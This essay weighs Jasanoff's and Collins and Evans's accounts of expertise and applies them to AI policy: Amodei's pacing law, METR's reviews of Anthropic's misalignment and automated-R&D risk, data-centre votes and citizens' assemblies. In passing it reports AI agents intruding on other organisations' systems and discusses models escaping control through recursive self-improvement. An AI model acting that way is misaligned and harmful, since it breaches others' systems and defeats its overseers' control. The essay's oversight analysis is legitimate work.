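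Jasanoff's own words on MMR are hard to find, and there may be none, so what she would recommend has to be inferred. The nearest is a list in which Jasanoff and Simmet include "vaccination against childhood disease" among the issues where scientists insist that facts come first, although people also care about who gains, who loses and whose definition of risk applies. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, Jasanoff (2022) discusses resistance to mask and vaccine mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. She accepts that specialists know things the public doesn't and that some popular claims are obviously false, but argues that ignorance doesn't explain why such claims take hold more easily in some societies than in others.

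For MMR, this suggests that officials should have explained how they monitored the vaccine's safety, investigated the parents' cases, and discussed openly why Britain offered one combined vaccine. They had a good reason, since spacing out separate doses leaves children unprotected for longer. Goldenberg, in *Public misunderstanding of science*, makes the related argument that calling MMR's opponents ignorant lets scientific agencies dismiss their concerns and decide by themselves how to frame the question of safety. Accepting any of this doesn't require believing that MMR causes autism, and officials could have done it all while continuing to vaccinate. The two recommendations are therefore mostly compatible. They conflict if listening to the parents looks like an admission that they might be right, and more of the public then refuses the vaccine.

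Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) make a much stronger accusation in *Virtual diversity revisited*. They write that STS colleagues "led by Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne" found themselves supporting parents who were convinced of the link, and never retracted that support as measles returned. In their notes, they base this on their own experience of debates. Collins recalls a 2010 conference panel in Tokyo that included Wynne. Evans has notes from a 2008 workshop in Lancaster at which Wynne and Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, said that the parents were asking "relevant questions" which others were unreasonably dismissing. They also cite two papers in which they say other researchers expressed a similar view.

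Neither recollection mentions Jasanoff. The only quotation from her comes from a 2022 talk, in which she said that expert institutions hold exactly the same kind of political authority as elected ones. That seems too strong, since voters can remove a government but not an epidemiological finding. But she was not talking about MMR, and the remark doesn't support the parents' theory. All this is very weak evidence about Jasanoff. It is better evidence about Wynne, though calling a question relevant is far from accepting the parents' answer.

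### Virtual diversity and the water in Flint

The accusation appeared in a reply to critics of a new proposal. In their 2024 paper, Collins and colleagues ask how science can absorb what outsiders know without losing its boundaries. They propose "virtual diversity", in which scientists take responsibility for gaining interactional expertise in the outsiders' field and bring that knowledge back. They want this to become a new norm of science.

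Much of the case for it rests on arithmetic. Even if Britain's scientists came from every occupation in proportion to its size, sheep farmers and specialists in radioactive fallout are so few that the scientists studying the Cumbrian fells would be very unlikely to include a farmer's child. They say that recruiting a more diverse profession is right as a matter of justice but seldom supplies the missing knowledge. They allow exceptions where the missing perspective is very widely shared. For example, as more women entered primatology, women in the field paid more attention to female animals and corrected a picture based on aggressive males.

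In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, the approach seems to have worked. Researchers spent a long time with the fishers and learned when the local fish spawned. The official closed season turned out to be at the wrong time there, and changing it helped both the fishers and conservation. Collins and colleagues also warn of "virtual diversity lite", where a scientist has a few superficial conversations and then claims to speak for a community.

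*Social Studies of Science* published four critical comments in 2025. In *Can democracy save children's lives?*, Laurent objected that the proposal separates questions of knowledge from questions of politics and must be radically reworked to account for legitimacy. Collins and colleagues answered that science and politics can remain different even when they are as hard to separate as the oil and water in an emulsion.

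Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, offered the most detailed counterexample. In Flint, Michigan, Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech professor and specialist on lead in water, concluded that the river water supplying the city had leached lead from the pipes. His intervention led Flint to return to its previous supply. Parthasarathy considered Edwards the kind of translator the proposal calls for, but argued that because he focused on lead, he failed to appreciate other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. She also feared that translation by scientists would erase the emotion and urgency that residents bring.

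Collins and colleagues replied that Edwards had solved one part of the problem and shown how others might be solved. They say a fuller practitioner of virtual diversity would have handled all the complaints somehow. That makes the proposal very hard to test, because they can attribute any failure to incomplete virtual diversity. The proposal also leaves open who would notice what the translator had missed. Flint's residents were well placed to notice, which is a practical reason to give them a continuing role rather than rely only on a scientist who has listened to them. Collins and colleagues also disagree with Parthasarathy about emotion. They think scientists have to become less emotional about their commitments before they can test them. This sounds right for measuring lead, but less so for deciding how quickly a city should act on the measurement.

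The reply also lists common ground with the four critics. Both sides want to protect expertise from the new American government, and they agree that values enter scientific practice, that policymakers should make policy and that scientists should only advise. Jasanoff was not one of the four, but she could probably accept this division of labour if citizens had some way to question the adviser as well as the minister, because an adviser who has chosen which harms to count has already made part of the decision. In *Judgment under Siege* she describes experts as delegates who act on the public's behalf under assumptions that the public can always reopen.

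## What each position implies for AI policy

Jasanoff came close to a general rule for such decisions in an August 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*. When physicists discover a subatomic particle, she said, the rest of us may be satisfied if a close-knit scientific community raises its own questions and finds answers its members accept. Collins and Evans say nearly the same about gravitational waves. In areas that affect more people, such as infectious disease, she thinks people may ask for more lay involvement, longer discussion and more transparency. To find the balance between an experts-only process and an open referendum, she suggests asking:

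1. Who set the question that the experts are answering?
2. Who claims to be an expert?
3. What gives them authority?
4. What evidence do they use?
5. Who oversees or criticises them?
6. What openings do people have to put opposing views?
7. How do people settle disagreements?

Jasanoff gives no formula for turning the answers into a decision. When the interviewer asked about fast-moving technologies such as AI and gene editing, she said it was never too late to think carefully about their direction. If there seems to be no time, she said, that is partly because societies have put innovation ahead of the greater good. She wants democracies to keep holding new technologies to account. She pointed out that intellectual property rights close many areas of knowledge to the public, which matters a good deal for AI.

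Collins has written about AI for decades, mostly about what machines can do. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that people had more to fear from deferring to computers that lack human understanding than from computers that surpass humans. The book predates today's models and is more about what computers can do than about who should govern them. Applying either position to a particular AI rule therefore means inferring from its general principles, and Jasanoff, Collins or Evans might reject the inference.

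### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a possible American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models too fast for people to keep control. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or the training itself. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with an employee's access, as supervisors do in banks. The law would also block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

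The most novel rule is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) linked this gap to investor pressure and the race with other companies. Amodei says the wait may grow, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when American rivals are only months apart.

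Collins and Evans would divide the work between specialists, who take part because of what they know, and citizens, who take part by right. Specialists should find out what a model can do, how likely it is to escape its developers' control, and how long a proper test takes. Citizens should decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and for whose benefit. Waiting longer to release a model could delay a medical treatment as well as a disaster, and patients and shareholders have different things to lose.

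The figure of 60 to 90 days combines a technical estimate with a judgement about acceptable risk. Evaluators can estimate how long they need to find a dangerous ability, but they cannot determine by testing how small the chance of missing one has to be. The caesium limit for Cumbrian lamb also combined the two. If Congress took the number from the industry as a technical finding, it would also be adopting the industry's judgement about risk.

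Collins and Evans's table of sciences suggests that they would not leave most AI policy to experts. Researchers could settle whether a given model is dangerous, but often haven't. How self-improvement will go, like the course of global warming, depends partly on what people decide to do about it. Collins and Evans would let politics lead at first for both kinds of science.

The specialists would be the people who train frontier models, test them or try to break them. A famous physicist with strong views about AI would have no more standing than anyone else. It is harder to find the equivalent of the sheep farmers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, mentions several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. The people who look after those systems know what an intrusion looked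 like to its target and what it took to notice it. A laboratory test might show that an agent can break in without showing that a small organisation would take weeks to find out.

Certificates matter less in AI research than they did in Cumbria. Farmers there could walk on the fell without the ministry's permission, but most outsiders can't do AI research because they lack access to the models. Collins and Evans's 2002 proposal offers little to address that.

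Jasanoff's first question is awkward for Amodei, because the talk of pace came largely from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. Asking how fast to go assumes that the companies will keep going. Amodei defends this assumption openly, saying he thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposed law, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism about safety more than he argues for it.

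How fast AI should develop can be a good question even when it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Hendrix reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording differed from poll to poll, but pace is clearly not just an insiders' concern. Asking about pace leaves out what AI should be for and who should profit from it, and Jasanoff would want those discussed too.

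The proposal does better on some of her other questions. Testers and evaluators would get their authority from law instead of a company's invitation, and they could stop a model as well as criticise it. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and injured people to be able to sue companies that fail to take reasonable care. These measures make room for opposing views, although a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. On Jasanoff's view, it would be natural to also require the regulator to publish the waiting period and risk thresholds in draft and respond to public comments, as American agencies already do with other rules.

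### Evidence inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has more experience than almost anyone of judging an AI company from outside. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

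The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected the case for it. That judgment takes expertise, and a vote could not have produced it. It resembles what Collins and Evans want from the Owls, who would tell governments both what experts think and how firmly they think it. But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

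The October reviewers had seen little but could publish all of it. METR soon got much more access. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that six METR staff had received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analyses. It could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. By November, the public therefore had to take much of what METR had seen on trust.

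What companies leave out can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which only someone with inside access could have told the public.

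Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and some METR staff have what METR itself calls "strong social ties" with AI company employees. That goes too far, since METR has published conclusions less reassuring than Anthropic's own. But Anthropic could dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

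Both positions have a problem when AI companies withhold evidence. Collins and Evans trust science because scientists aspire to report honestly what they find. A company that withholds evidence to protect its lead also has other aims, so their position seems to require evaluators with a legal right of access and funding from outside the companies. Jasanoff's questions about evidence and oversight immediately reveal the weakness, but including more citizens in the decision would not fix it, because they couldn't see the redacted evidence either.

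### Electricity bills and water

American voters, meanwhile, were deciding whether to restrict AI data centers. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, reported that the industry lost all but one of 41 local measures across ten states in November 2026. The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on energy and water use, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints hardly resemble the catastrophe that worries Amodei.

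Collins and Evans's position easily accommodates votes on data centres. Siting a data centre is much like siting a quarry, which they give as an example of a decision for residents and planners to make together. On their view, people who understand electricity pricing should judge whether a data centre would raise bills, a question voters may get wrong, but voters should decide whether to accept higher bills.

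The votes support Jasanoff more, because they show how much depends on who frames the issue. A law on waiting periods could work perfectly and still address none of these complaints. The votes don't show that voters are unworried about catastrophe, since the measures were not about that. A town also can't refuse AI by refusing a data centre. The developer may build in the next county, or the refusals may together slow the whole industry without anyone having decided how fast it should move.

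Jasanoff's first question applies to voters too. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected signatures to force a December vote on two bond issues for a data centre project, one of them worth up to $50 billion. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, points out that this was not a direct vote on whether to build the data centre. Residents who opposed building it could only vote against the financing.

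### An assembly for the world

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would ask ordinary people directly how fast frontier AI should advance. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the rest. If AI is like this, companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but they lack assurance that their rivals are slowing down too.

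Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators whom the labs bring in, and who use the labs' own risk thresholds, can't convince a rival. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

Much depends on whether the AI race really is a stag hunt. Hendrix quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would rather win than slow down along with its rivals. If it were assured that they had slowed down, it would conclude only that they had fallen behind.

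Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from specialists, question them and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already proposed random selection for AI in Fortune (2023). They wanted the United Nations to commission the process, and suggested that leaders in AI and in participatory democracy help design it, along with former assembly members from the Global North and South. A worldwide lottery is feasible. Organisers of a 2021 climate assembly drew 100 places on the map, weighted by population, and recruited a member from each. The assembly presented a declaration to that year's UN climate conference, but governments did not have to follow it.

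An AI assembly could have the same problem. Landemore and Tang rely on assurance and reject coercion, so its influence would depend on whether companies and governments believed it. Democracy Without Borders records an earlier suggestion by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas that a worldwide assembly should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That would give citizens direct power, but over only one company. To block training everywhere, an assembly would need authority from governments, which would make it less independent of them.

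Collins and Evans would probably like the format of a citizens' assembly, given how highly Evans and Plows value juries of citizens with no prior involvement. But they would doubt that the assembly could verify whether a lab has really slowed down. That is a matter of fact, and people chosen by lottery have no special ability to check it, so they would be passing on what evaluators had told them. It would be better for the assembly to decide how much risk is acceptable, and perhaps choose the evaluators, and for the evaluators to do the checking.

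Jasanoff might welcome the assembly's independence, but she would ask whether members could change the question. A title that invites people to set the pace already limits what they can decide, and AI leaders who help design the process could narrow it further. Landemore's own interests go beyond the pace of AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), she discusses why officials, experts and companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits by themselves. Jasanoff's work on civic epistemology raises another doubt. If Americans, Britons and Germans trust different kinds of expert advice, a single assembly may struggle to be credible in both Washington and Beijing.

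### Objections to deciding either way

Many people doubt that the public can decide fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that within four years, AI models went from barely managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. A citizens' assembly could not meet for each new model, but it could decide in advance what level of danger should trigger a delay, and officials could then apply that rule within hours. DemNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, sees their slowness as a possible advantage, because it could allow just enough time for a legitimate and safe decision. A standing assembly might manage to review a rule in 60 to 90 days, but it would have little chance of doing so in 14.

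Secrecy is a harder problem. Some evidence about AI could help a rival company or someone building a weapon, and a few hundred citizens from around the world can't be relied on to keep it quiet. When an American trial involves classified information, the judge may let the jury see a summary instead of the original. Evaluators could do the same for an assembly, explaining what they had seen, how sure they were and what they had to leave out. METR already does part of this when it describes the evidence it couldn't discuss. The citizens would then depend heavily on the evaluators, so it would matter a great deal who appointed them.

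Most people can't judge whether a test of an AI model is any good, just as Collins's audiences couldn't see what was wrong with the train crash. Under either position they don't need to, because their task is to say which risks are worth taking and what else the experts should examine. They do need to understand how uncertain the experts are. "Probably safe, because it isn't yet very capable" calls for a different policy from "probably safe, because the safeguards work", but a careless summary would reduce both to "low risk".

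One difficulty with leaving the decision to experts is that many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry shouldn't police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company, Anthropic, led the race and prepared to sell shares. It listed on the stock market in November. The reply is that a financial interest doesn't make a finding false, and that the delay Amodei wants is costly to Anthropic. Those are good reasons to hear evidence from company researchers, but not to let them set the limit. Collins and Evans imagine financiers who own sheep farms to distinguish owning a farm from knowing about sheep. A researcher with shares in an AI company has both a financial stake and relevant knowledge, but only the knowledge justifies giving them a say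 in the technical assessment.

Experts can also do careful work on too narrow a question. METR's reviews covered models acting on unintended aims and the automation of research, and they contain nothing for a household worried about its electricity bill. Defenders of expert decision can reply that a narrow question allows a careful answer, and that utility regulators and town councils exist to handle bills and water. This works as long as some public body is responsible for each of the other questions. Clarksville's voters could refuse the bonds, but no ballot there let them vote on what the data centre's AI should be for.
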